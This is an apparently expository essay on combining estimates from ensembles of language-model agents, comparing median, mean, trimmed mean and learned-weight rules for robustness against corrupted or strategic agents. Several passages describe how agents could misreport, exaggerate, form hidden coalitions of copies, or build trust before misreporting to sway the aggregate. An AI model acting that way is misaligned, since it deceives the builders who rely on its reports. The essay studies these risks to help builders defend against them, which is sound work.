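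In a demonstration on one question, Jo and Park started with eight honest evaluators and added corrupted ones that gave full marks to a corrupted worker and zero to every other worker. The system chose a correct answer with up to six corrupted evaluators. With seven, it chose the corrupted worker's answer, even though eight of the fifteen evaluators were still honest. The ordinary median of the total scores would not have chosen that answer. Based on the honest scores Jo and Park list, two correct answers would have tied at a median of 66, and the corrupted worker's answer would have received 39.

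Collecting reports first gives up any improvement that discussion might have brought. For copies of one model, that loss is close to zero, since the Fermi teams gained 0.8% from debate and at least as much from revising alone. A builder can keep that gain by letting each agent recheck its own work before it reports. For different models, the best estimate of the loss is the 4% improvement that Schneider and Schramm measured in groups where every agent was sound.

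The case for discussion is stronger when one agent has information that the others lack. If four agents report 100 and a fifth has found a document that puts the value at 160, the median of the initial reports is 100, but discussion could bring everyone to 160. However, a corrupted agent with a forged document would look the same to the other four. Schneider and Schramm tried to test whether discussion helps when agents have different information by giving each model different facts, but the facts didn't improve the forecasts even without discussion, so the question remains open.

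A builder who wants discussion can still store the first reports and compare the medians from before and after it. In the five-agent example, the second median of 149.3 lies outside the range of the honest agents' first reports, 90 to 120. Even someone who doesn't know which agent is corrupted would see that four agents moved towards the fifth. They couldn't tell whether evidence or a lie persuaded the four, but they would know whose argument to check.

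## Agents that anticipate the rule

An agent can work properly and still report something other than its best estimate. If it has a stake in the result and knows how the builder will combine the reports, it can report whichever number brings the aggregate closest to the value it wants. An agent that bargains over a price for a customer has such a stake, and a judge that grades answers from its own developer's models may have one. Economists have proved that an agent can't gain by misreporting when the builder takes the median, provided that each agent cares only about the aggregate, wants a value that doesn't depend on what other agents know, and acts alone.

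### Why a misreport gains nothing under the median

An agent's *target* is the value it would most like the aggregate to take. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) defines an agent's preferences as *single-peaked* if it always prefers the nearer of two values on the same side of its target. The definition doesn't compare values on opposite sides, so an agent may mind an overshoot more than an equal undershoot. Under a strategyproof rule, an agent can't do better than to report its target, whatever the others do.

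Suppose the number of agents is odd. Sort the reports of all the agents except one, and let L and H be the two middle values. If the remaining agent reports a number below L, the median of all the reports is L. If it reports a number above H, the median is H, and if it reports anything in between, the median is its own report. The agent can therefore choose any aggregate from L to H and nothing else. This leaves three cases:

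- The target lies between L and H. An honest report makes the aggregate equal to the target.
- The target lies above H. An honest report makes the aggregate H, the closest value the agent can reach.
- The target lies below L. An honest report makes the aggregate L, again the closest value within reach.

An agent does at least as well by reporting its target as by reporting anything else, so it doesn't need to know the other reports. Take five agents with targets of 10, 20, 30, 80 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. If all are honest, the median is 30. The agent with target 80 faces reports of 10, 20, 30 and 90, so it can only move the median between 20 and 30. Reporting 80 gives 30, as would reporting 31 or 100.

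The proof fails for an even number of agents if the builder averages the two middle reports. With reports of 10, 20, 30 and 80, the median is then 25, and the agent with target 30 can make it 30 by reporting 40. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out that returning the report at any fixed place in the sorted list is strategyproof, so the builder can fix this by always returning the lower of the two middle reports.

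The theorem concerns the aggregate an agent is aiming for, which may differ from its best estimate. Suppose an agent's best estimate is 100 and its instructions are to push the aggregate towards 130. Under the median it has no reason to report 290, as it might under the mean, but it will still report 130. The median therefore removes the exaggeration but not the bias, which moves the result within the limits that apply to any corrupted minority.

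An agent might also fail to see that honesty is best. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that the median is not obviously strategyproof with three or more voters. A rule is obviously strategyproof if the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of a lie. Under the median, an agent with target 80 could end up with 20 if it is honest and everyone else reports 20, but with 80 if it lies and everyone else reports 80. It has to compare its options case by case to see that the lie never helps. The obviously strategyproof rules combine the lowest report, the highest report and the choice of a single agent, so they lose most of the benefit of an ensemble.

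### Moulin's fixed votes

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified the other rules that give the same protection as the median when agents report only their targets. His theorem, as *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) states it, covers rules that treat all agents alike and are efficient, meaning that they never return a value when another would suit some agents better and none worse. Such a rule is strategyproof on single-peaked preferences if and only if it returns the median of the N reports and N − 1 values that the builder fixes in advance.

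Economists call the fixed values phantom votes. Placing half of them at the bottom of the scale and half at the top gives the ordinary median, while placing all of them at the bottom gives the lowest report. With five agents and phantom votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the sorted list in the example is 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 80, 90, and the result is its median, 40.

Fixed votes let a builder pull the result towards an earlier estimate without giving any agent a reason to exaggerate. But if all four fixed votes have the same value, the rule becomes the one that Todo and colleagues found to withstand agents reporting under extra identities, and that rule makes little use of the reports.

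The theorem excludes every rule that averages two or more agents' reports, because no set of fixed votes reproduces an average. The excluded rules include the mean, the geometric mean, the log-odds mean and any trimmed mean that keeps more than one report.

### Exaggeration under the mean

If the other agents' reports add up to S, an agent that reports r makes the mean (S + r)/N. To bring the mean to its target t, it should report

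r = Nt − S

cut to the nearest end of the scale if the result falls outside it. If the five agents expect one another to be honest, their best replies are as follows.

| Target | Sum of the other four reports | 5 × target − sum | Best reply on 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 220 | −170 | 0 |
| 20 | 210 | −110 | 0 |
| 30 | 200 | −50 | 0 |
| 80 | 150 | 250 | 100 |
| 90 | 140 | 310 | 100 |

The mean is 46 when the agents report honestly and 40 when they report strategically. The three with low targets want a result below 40 but already report 0, and the other two want a higher one but already report 100. The strategic reports are therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no agent can gain by changing its report alone. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, cite a proof by Renault and Trannoy that the mean has only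 one equilibrium when all targets differ, and that at most one agent in that equilibrium reports a number between the two ends of the scale.

The strategic result of 40 is also the median of the agents' honest reports combined with fixed votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80. When agents are strategic, the mean in effect becomes a median with fixed votes spread evenly over the scale, so the result depends heavily on the permitted range. If the builder allows reports from 0 to 1000 and the targets stay the same, the agent with target 90 reports 450, the others report 0, and the mean rises from 40 to 90. The ordinary median would stay at 30. If the scale had no limits in either direction, agents with different targets would keep countering one another with more extreme reports and never settle.

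An agent needs the other reports to calculate its exact best reply, but it often needs only a rough guess of them to know whether to report above or below its target. The agent with target 10 can report 0 as soon as it expects the mean to be well above 10.

### Exaggeration under the trimmed mean

If the builder drops w reports from each end and averages the M = N − 2w that remain, the best reply for an agent with target t is M × t minus the sum of the M − 1 middle reports from the other agents. A reply below the w-th lowest or above the w-th highest of the other reports has the same effect as a reply equal to that report. When M is 1, the rule is the median, there is nothing to subtract, and the best reply is t.

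Trimming removes the incentive to exaggerate for agents with the most extreme targets, but not for those further in. If the builder drops one report from each end, honest reports in the example give (20 + 30 + 80)/3 = 43.3. The agent with target 80 can raise this to 46.7 by reporting 100, because the builder then drops the 100 and keeps the 90 instead. The agent with target 30 can lower the result to 36.7 by reporting 0. The agents with targets 10 and 90 cannot gain by exaggerating on their own, because the builder already drops their reports.

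Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, worked out how such agents respond to any amount of trimming short of the median. Agents whose targets lie below the final result report the bottom of the scale, and those whose targets lie above it report the top. The result again equals the median of the agents' honest reports and certain fixed votes.

| Rule | Result of honest reports | Result of strategic reports | Equivalent fixed votes |
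|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 46 | 40 | 20, 40, 60, 80 |
| Trimmed mean, one off each end | 43.3 | 33.3 | 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 0, 0, 100, 100 |

More trimming moves the strategic result closer to the median target and further from the middle of the scale. Light trimming therefore doesn't stop exaggeration. Louis and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a moderate result may do best with no trimming.

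The calculation looks for results that no group of agents could improve for all its members, because Nash equilibrium alone gives no prediction when the rule trims extreme reports. If all five agents report 95, none of them can change the median or the trimmed mean by itself, so 95 is an equilibrium even though every agent would prefer a lower number. Under the median, an agent can avoid contributing to such a result by reporting honestly, which never leaves it worse off than another report would.

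### Votes on bins and medians that must add up

Voting on bins gives agents a different reason to misreport. Suppose the five agents choose among the bins 0–19, 20–39, 40–59, 60–79 and 80–100, and the bin with the most votes wins. If all vote honestly, 0–19 gets one vote, and 20–39 and 80–100 get two each. The agent with target 10 much prefers 20–39 to 80–100, so it can break the tie by moving its vote towards the others, from 0–19, which cannot win, to 20–39.

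The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* shows that such opportunities are general. Every deterministic rule for choosing among three or more alternatives, any of which can win, can be manipulated in some situation unless one voter dictates the result (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026, *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*). Moulin's rules escape the theorem because he considers only single-peaked preferences. A vote on bins ignores their order, so that restriction does not make it strategyproof. A builder who wants bins can instead take the median bin (20–39 here), which is a strategyproof rule.

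The normalised median, which Wilson and Bash used for multiple-choice forecasts, has a similar weakness. Puppe and Rollmann give an example that also works for probabilities. Five agents give three options these percentages: 20/20/60, 10/65/25, 10/8/82, 70/10/20 and 5/10/85. The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80, so rescaling gives 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If the first agent understates the third option by reporting 35/35/30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. Rescaling then raises the first two options and gives 20, 20 and 60, which is exactly the agent's original estimate.

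### How people report under each rule

People exaggerate their reports under the mean. Louis and colleagues put 135 students at the University of Cyprus into groups of five, and each group chose a number from 1 to 100. Every student had a target and earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's number and the target. A third of the students played under the mean, a third under the trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest reports, and a third under the median. Each student played about 80 rounds.

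| Average distance of the group's number from | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic prediction | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| Result of honest reports | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| Median target | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| Average target | 8.45 | 8.21 | 11.24 |

Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at one end of the scale, and the results were closer to the prediction for strategic voting than to the one for honest voting. Under the median, the groups came close to the median target, which is a success only if the builder wants to know the median target. The median did worst at recovering the average target, even though students exaggerated much more under the other two rules. Louis and colleagues had chosen sets of targets on which the rules would differ, so the gap between the rules would be smaller for targets spread evenly around the middle. The students could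 also see everyone's targets and votes during a round, which made strategic play unusually easy. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), still concludes that voters exaggerate unless trimming is extreme.

People do not necessarily report honestly under the median, despite its guarantee. Puppe and Rollmann asked 120 students, again in groups of five, to divide a budget of 100 between three projects. Under the mean, 6% of votes were honest, compared with 19% under the normalised median. But about 60% of votes under the normalised median were best replies to honest voting by the others, because many lies have no effect on a median. Students whose vote could decide the result were honest more often than the rest (42% compared with 19%, when students knew everyone's targets). Nobody in the first agent's position found the manipulation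 described above.

A lie that doesn't change the median can still damage the builder's records. If an agent with target 80 reports 100, the median stays the same, but the log shows 100. A builder who later uses the logs to measure spread, or to decide which agents to trust, would be working with false data.

Under the mean, the share of honest votes among students who didn't know the others' targets also fell with experience, from 21% in the first period to 2% in the fifth. An agent that keeps no memory between questions would not learn this way, though it might work out the strategy from the description of the rule.

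Evidence from professional judges is more favourable to light trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analysed 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, where judges mark each run from 0 to 100. Until a rule change in the 2018/19 season, organisers averaged the scores of five judges. Afterwards they used six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. After it, the differences were −0.10 and +0.21. With controls for the run and the judge, the favouritism was statistically significant before the change and mostly insignificant afterwards.

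An automatic alert for large gaps between scores, which organisers introduced a season later, may also have contributed. Unlike the students, the judges have reputations to protect. Public results sheets mark dropped scores, so a judge who favours a compatriot too openly risks embarrassment. The students earned money only from the result. A language-model agent with a stake in the aggregate and no reputation is more like the students, so the laboratory finding is the safer guide for such agents.

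### What language-model agents have been shown to do

No study appears to have tested how language-model agents with assigned targets report under both the mean and the median. The closest experiments test separate parts of the ability to anticipate the aggregation rule.

Anticipating the rule partly means predicting what others will report. In a common guessing game, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects an average of 50 chooses 33, a player who expects others to choose 33 chooses 22, and the only equilibrium is 0. Researchers call the number of such steps a player's level. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), larger models open with lower guesses, which means they reason through more steps, and an agent keeps its level when it plays the game repeatedly.

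*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports an experiment in which 28 models played the game 50 times under each of three prompts. For some models, the median guess was 0 under two of the prompts. Individual models often guessed 0 in some trials but not in others. Agents that run the same model may therefore differ in how strategically they reason on the same question.

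These results suggest that many models could exploit the mean, which usually takes much less reasoning. In the five-target example, one step is enough to reach the equilibrium. But models in the guessing game are told to win, so the results don't show whether an agent would misreport when a builder only asks for an estimate.

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a version of the game in which players try to guess two thirds of the median. This again differs from the situation of an agent with a target, which tries to move the aggregate rather than match a fraction of it. Models' guesses in this version may partly reflect an error in the prompt, where one of the two worked examples names the wrong winner. The numbers in that example have a median of 19, and two thirds of 19 is 12.7, so 14 should beat 11, which the prompt names as the winner.

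Another part is finding a profitable lie when the other votes are known. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a test of 600 small elections, half of which one voter can manipulate, under five voting rules. They published no results for language models, and found no peer-reviewed study that measures how often models discover such lies. They calculated that a random ballot improves the result in 22% of the elections that can be manipulated, and in 27% of those decided by the most first-place votes. A model would have to do clearly better than that to show strategic skill. The test gives voters random rankings rather than single-peaked preferences, and it does not include the median rule.

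Human results are a weak substitute for the missing experiment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in games from experimental economics, including one in which players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common fund. People usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but only one of the models reproduced that decline.

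Builders can run a small version of the missing experiment on their own agents. They could tell an agent that its target is 80, that four other agents will probably average 40, and that the program will take the mean, then repeat the question with the median instead. An agent that reports 100 under the mean and 80 under the median is adjusting its report to the rule. Running each prompt many times would show how often it does so.

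### Agents rewarded for agreement

The median's protection against strategic misreporting assumes that an agent's incentives depend on the aggregate and not on how its own report compares with the others. A builder can break this assumption by accident, for example by giving more weight to agents that agree with the panel or by training agents to match the panel's median. An agent rewarded this way maximizes its reward by reporting its best guess of the other agents' median, whatever its own estimate.

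Suppose all the agents know that quantities of this kind average 100, and each also finds one clue that is as informative as this background knowledge. An agent whose clue points to 140 should estimate 120, halfway between the two. It should also expect the other agents' clues to centre on 120 and their estimates on 110. If its reward depends on agreeing with the others, it reports 110. If it expects the others to reason the same way, it reports 105, and one more step of this reasoning gives 102.5. In the limit, every agent reports 100, and the aggregate contains no information from their clues.

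The median cannot recover the clues, because the reports no longer depend on them. More capable agents could make the problem worse, since each further step of reasoning moves the reports closer to 100.

Ski judges who don't want their scores publicly dropped have a similar incentive to guess their colleagues' scores. Krumer and colleagues found little sign that judges acted on it. For runs with a judge from the athlete's country, the spread of scores stayed about the same after trimming began, whereas herding would have narrowed it.

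Builders can avoid this incentive by judging each agent on how close its own reports come to the true values, once those are known.

### Agents that only want the truth

Agents with no stake except accuracy may still have reason to report dishonestly. In 1996 the political scientists Austen-Smith and Banks showed that honest voting need not be rational in a jury, even when all the jurors want the correct verdict. As *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* explains, a juror's vote matters only when it is *pivotal*, meaning that it decides the outcome, and the even balance of the other votes in that situation is itself evidence about the case.

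The same reasoning applies to the median of probabilities. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. If it is going to happen, a decisive news story exists, and each of five agents independently finds it with a probability of 40%. Otherwise there is no story. An agent that finds the story reports 1. An agent that finds nothing should estimate 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. If two agents find the story, the honest reports are 1, 1, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.375. The median is 0.375, although two agents know the event will happen.

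An agent that found nothing can reason that its report matters only if the other four are split two against two. In that case two of them have found the story, the event is certain, and the most accurate aggregate is 1. The agent should therefore report 1 even though its own estimate is 0.375. If all the agents reason this way, the median is always 1, whatever they found.

This is consistent with the proof that honesty is best under the median, because that proof assumes each agent's target is fixed. Here each agent's goal is an accurate aggregate, so its target depends on the other agents' evidence.

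The group can do better than it would with honest reports if its members take different roles. When the event is going to happen, honest reports produce a median of 1 only if at least three of the five agents find the story, which has a probability of 32%. If two agents always report 1 and the other three are honest, only one of those three needs to find it, and the probability rises to 78%. When the event is not going to happen, the median is 0.375 under both arrangements. Five copies of one model with identical prompts would find it hard to divide the roles without communicating.

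A builder can do better without asking agents to misreport. In this example, returning the highest report gives the right answer whenever at least one agent finds the story, which happens with 92% probability. That works only because the story is conclusive, and a single faulty agent could make the result wrong. It is safer to have agents submit their evidence along with their numbers, so that a decisive document counts even if only a minority of agents find it.

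According to *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, laboratory experiments with human juries support the theory that voters consider the cases in which their vote would be pivotal. The guessing-game results don't show whether language models reason this way, because every player's number in that game is compared with the same target and no player has private evidence.

### Agents that act together

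In Moulin's model, no group of agents can misreport together in a way that improves the median for all its members. Suppose honest reports give a median of m and a group wants a higher result. To raise the median, at least one member with a target of m or below must report a number above m. The median then moves away from that member's target, so that member loses. The same argument applies to lowering the median. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) proves that strategyproof rules also prevent manipulation by groups in a broader setting, where some agents have a value they like least and prefer results further away from it.

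In the five-agent example, the agents with targets 80 and 90 cannot raise the median of 30 alone. They need help from one of the other three, and that agent would lose by helping them. This protection disappears if the two can compensate the third agent, or if one operator controls all three and cares only about their total payoff. If those three report 85, the median is 85 whatever the other two agents report.

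A majority of agents that share a target can set the median without lying. If three of five agents have a target of 85 and report it honestly, the median is 85. The median is strategyproof here, but the builder still gets the majority's target instead of an estimate. The simplest way to create such a majority is to run duplicate agents under one operator's control.

Agents may also pursue a common aim without exchanging messages. Copies of one base model that receive the same instructions will tend to choose the same target and similar reports, just as they share errors when they are honest. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out from the rest. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models in games that require this kind of coordination. In an ensemble,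 round numbers and the ends of the scale are obvious candidates for focal points.

A hidden coalition needs much less coordination to shift a median than agents need to agree on a common number. If three of five agents each report anything above 80, the median is above 80. The language models that Berdoz and colleagues tested failed to agree on a common number in more than half of their runs, but that would not have stopped a majority of them from pushing a median upwards. Having agents report separately therefore doesn't by itself prevent a majority from acting together, so builders also need to check how many agents have the same operator or instructions.

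## Rules that use more than the reports

If every agent's report is 40 too high, no one can detect the error from the reports alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that their limit on aggregation does not apply to procedures that use other information, such as questions with known answers. Solved questions, records of each agent's accuracy, and records of how often the agents agree can each help reduce errors that the median leaves in place. But the median also protects against a corrupted minority and exaggeration, and a rule that uses more information can lose both protections.

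### Correcting the result with solved questions

The simplest method keeps the aggregation rule unchanged and corrects its output. For each of their 15 models, Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the true value from the average logarithm of the model's answers. They fitted each line on nine tenths of the 529 Fermi questions, used it to correct the estimates for the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth.

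For the middle model, the correction raised the gain of a team of thirty over a single agent from 1.5% to 4.3%. The largest gain was 12.9%, and some teams became slightly less accurate. The improvement came from removing the model's overall bias. The variance of the question-level error hardly changed, rising by 0.5% for the middle model.

A line can't remove the question-level error because it gives the same correction to every question with the same estimate. If a model answers one million to two questions whose true values are 100,000 and 10 million, no function of the estimate can correct both. The fitted lines also did not undo the models' tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Their slopes were below one, which pulls estimates toward the middle, although correcting this tendency seems to require stretching them. The best-fitting line has such a slope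 because extreme estimates tend to contain extreme errors.

The correction needs several hundred questions with known answers and assumes that new questions resemble them. It works equally well when applied to a median, and a corrupted minority then gains no extra influence. If its slope is below one, the correction slightly shrinks any shift the minority causes on the logarithmic scale.

Correcting the median for bias also changes what strategic agents should report. Suppose the builder halves every median because the agents usually overestimate by a factor of two. An agent that knows this and wants a final result of 100 should report 200, whatever the others report. The median still limits exaggeration, because the agent has no reason to go beyond 200. But its report no longer equals its target, and doubling the report cancels the correction.

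### Weights learned from past forecasts

A builder can also learn how much each agent should count. Douven trained two such rules on 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and tested them on his 94 clean ones. The first, *logistic regression*, multiplies each of the 15 models' probabilities by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total s into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The second is a small neural network, which can also combine the forecasts in non-linear ways.

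| Rule on the 94 clean questions | Brier score | On the correct side of 0.5 | Pairs with the true statement ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.313 | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% | 65.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4% | 63.3% |

Both learned rules beat the mean by a wide margin, but always answering 0.5 scores 0.250. The network scored worse than that, and the regression was better by only 0.009. If the regression's forecasts were typically 0.15 away from 0.5, the standard error of that 0.009 lead would be about 0.015 on 94 questions. Douven doesn't test either rule against a constant forecast.

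Douven's tests against the mean give mixed results. The network was closer to the outcome than the mean on 62 of the 94 questions, which is significant (p = 0.002), but its average advantage was only just significant. The regression had a larger average advantage (p = 0.002) but won on only 46 questions (p = 0.84). Douven infers that the regression wins by a large margin on a few questions. A constant forecast of 0.5 would show the same pattern. It beats the mean whenever the mean is on the wrong side of 0.5, which also happened on 46 questions, and it would improve on the mean by 0.063, compared with the regression's 0.072. Most of the regression's gain may therefore come from keeping its forecasts closer to 0.5.

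The last column of the table is better evidence that the learned rules found some information. A rule with no information would rank the true statement higher in half of the pairs on average, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Both learned rules are more than two standard errors above half.

Douven also searched for a short formula that imitates such a network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the same conversion as the regression. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, close to the regression with all 15 models. Its output is always cautious, lying between 0.27 and 0.73 and equaling 0.5 when the two models agree. The test was not entirely fair, because Douven derived the formula from a network trained on his initial collection, which contains 48 of the 94 clean questions.

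### Why a good weight can be negative

Nine of the regression's 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those nine models lowered the result. A negative weight can be useful when two models err together but one errs further. Suppose model A's errors have a standard deviation of 10, model B's have 15, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Let k be the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 1.5, and r the correlation. The weight on B that minimises the variance is

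(1 − rk) / (1 + k² − 2rk) = −0.64

and A's weight is 1.64. If A reports 110 and B reports 130, the combined estimate is 97, below both reports. B usually errs in the same direction as A but further, so the gap between them indicates which way both are wrong. The typical error falls from 10 for A alone to 8.8. A median could never return 97, because it always lies within the range of the reports.

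This may not be what happened in Douven's data. On his initial 208 questions, all five local models gave false statements higher probabilities than true ones more often than not, and a model like that can get a negative weight because of its own errors alone. Negative weights may also be due to chance. With 15 overlapping forecasts and 160 questions, raising one model's weight and lowering a similar model's hardly changes the fit, so chance patterns in the sample can make some weights large and opposite in sign.

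Leaked outcomes could have the same effect. If one model can recall an outcome and another can't, subtracting the second model's estimate from the first's isolates the recalled information, which doesn't help on a new question. Douven treats the leaks as a handicap that his rules overcame, and says it is an open question whether the weights would stay the same with clean training data. The paper doesn't list the weights, so it is hard to tell the explanations apart.

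### What learned weights expose

Learned weights lack the median's protection against a corrupted minority, because one agent with a non-zero weight can move a weighted sum of quantities without limit. If model B in the example adds a zero and reports 1300, the combined estimate becomes −647.

Although probabilities are bounded, an attacker can still change the result by corrupting one heavily weighted agent. In the two-model formula, if Claude Haiku answers 0.5, whoever controls Gemini Pro can choose any result from 0.38 to 0.62, and the other 13 models have no influence. In a median of 15, one corrupted agent can move the result only as far as a report next to the original median.

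The incentive to exaggerate also returns, and for some agents it reverses. Suppose an agent's weight in the regression is −2 and the result is 50%. If the agent raises its forecast from 0.2 to 0.8, the result falls to 23%. An agent that wants a low result and knows its weight is negative will therefore report a high forecast. Keeping the weights secret helps only until an agent can compare several of its reports with the published results.

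A *weighted median* keeps more of the protection. The builder sorts the reports and adds up their weights from the lowest report until the sum reaches half of the total, and the report at that point is the result. If the weights are fixed in advance and nonnegative, a single agent can still only move the result between two limits set by the others, so honesty remains its best strategy. An attacker must control half of the weight, which may take fewer than half of the agents. With weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the heavy agent and one other are enough.

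If the weights depend on past accuracy, an agent can also report accurately until it has a large weight and then misreport. A weighted median can't use negative weights, so it can't exploit a pattern in which one model errs further than another.

### Weights from accuracy, and accuracy from agreement

For multiple-choice answers, the best weights have a simple formula under strong assumptions. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, assume that agents err independently once the correct answer is given. They also shuffle the options so that each agent's errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. If an agent is right with probability x on questions with K options, its best weight is

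ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of an option by a factor that depends on the agent's accuracy, and taking logarithms turns these factors into weights that add. With two options, agents that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time get weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. The first three weights add up to 2.64, so those agents overrule the best one only when all three disagree with it. The weighted vote is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best agent alone.

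Agents' accuracies can be measured on questions with known answers or, if the assumptions hold, estimated from how often the agents agree. Suppose three agents answer yes/no questions. The first agrees with the second 74% of the time and with the third 66% of the time, and the second and third agree 62% of the time. If the agents err independently and are all better than chance, the only accuracies that fit these rates are 90%, 80% and 70%. One of Ai and colleagues' methods estimates accuracies this way and then applies the weights above.

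Their other method adapts an idea that Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017 for human crowds. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the answer that is more popular than predicted wins. If 35% answer "no" when the group predicted 20%, "no" can win. When agents are asked for predictions, a strategic agent can help its preferred answer by predicting that nobody else will choose it. Ai and colleagues instead estimate the predictions from how often the agents have given the same answers.

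In their small example, four agents answer yes/no questions. The first two are always right and the other two toss coins. If the true answer is yes and both coin-tossers say no, the vote is tied.

1. For each agent, the original rule predicts the chance of a yes from each other agent's answer and averages the three predictions. The first agent always agrees with the second, which said yes, and agrees with the coin-tossers half of the time. Its predicted chance is (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3.
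2. The second agent's predicted chance is also 2/3, and each coin-tosser's is 1/2. The total is 7/3 predicted yes votes. Only two agents said yes, so yes is less popular than predicted and the rule wrongly returns no.
3. The new rule, *Inverse Surprising Popularity*, predicts each vote as if the other agents had given the opposite answers. The first agent's predicted chance becomes (0 + ½ + ½)/3 = 1/3, and the total falls to 5/3. Two yes votes now exceed the prediction, so the rule returns yes.

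The new rule gives more weight to agents that agree more often than chance would predict. If errors are independent, only knowledge of the truth can produce such agreement. But copies of one model also agree. Suppose two of four agents are copies that always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. The other two err independently and are each right 80% of the time. The rule then sides with the copies in every tie, although they are wrong in 91% of ties. It is right on 60% of all questions, compared with 72% for a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

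Ai and colleagues extend their proofs to questions of varying difficulty, where agents err together on the hard ones. The extension still assumes that agents answer any given question independently of one another and are equally likely to choose each wrong option, so it does not cover a misconception that several models share.

They tested the methods on real questions with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The models predicted which of two replies people would prefer (UltraFeedback), answered exam questions with four options (MMLU), and predicted which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers (ARMMAN).

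| Dataset | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Weights from agreement | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Both methods beat the vote on all three datasets, and Ai and colleagues report significant gains (p < 0.001). The even number of models explains much of the gain. With two options and four models of similar accuracy, no model's weight can exceed the other three combined, so accuracy weights can change the result only when the vote is tied. A fifth model would remove the ties and probably most of the gain on those two datasets. The test with a larger ensemble used eight models, so it had ties too.

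They also tested MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17.2% right, Inverse Surprising Popularity 18.7%, and the agreement-based weights 24.8%. Even the best method roughly matched random guessing among four options, though scores on questions selected this way are bound to be low.

On yes/no questions, a majority vote is a median, and a vote with fixed, non-negative weights is a weighted median with the same protections. Estimating the weights from agreement between agents weakens those protections, because corrupted agents can coordinate their answers. Suppose four of nine agents are corrupted and always give the same answer as one another, unrelated to the truth. The other five are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Inverse Surprising Popularity chooses the corrupted agents' answer even when all five sound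 agents vote against it, whereas a majority vote would follow the five.

### Forecasts that are reliable but dependent

A builder can sometimes learn from which forecasts occur together, without knowing any outcomes. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the events to which it gives probability p, a share p happen. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) ask what follows if several forecasters are calibrated but the dependence between their forecasts is unknown. Their opening example has two weather forecasters.

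| Part of the period | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Implied chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Forecaster 1 says 2/3 only in the last third, so it must rain on two thirds of those days. Likewise, forecaster 2 says 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on two thirds of those days too. Forecaster 1 says 1/3 in the first two thirds, so it must rain on a third of those days, and the rain in the first third already accounts for all of them. It therefore never rains in the middle third, but the mean and the median both give 1/3 there because both forecasters say 1/3. Over the whole period, the mean and the median have an expected Brier score of 0.204, compared with 0.148 for the implied chances of 2/3, 0 and 2/3.

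The forecasts usually leave several possibilities open, so Guo and colleagues choose the decisions with the best guaranteed payoff over all the possibilities that calibration allows. With perfectly calibrated forecasters, this guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff from following the best single forecaster, and sometimes no higher. In one example, a decision-maker who uses knowledge of the forecasters' dependence earns 5/3 a day on average. The guaranteed payoff is 23/14, about 1.4% less, which is the same as the payoff from following the second forecaster alone.

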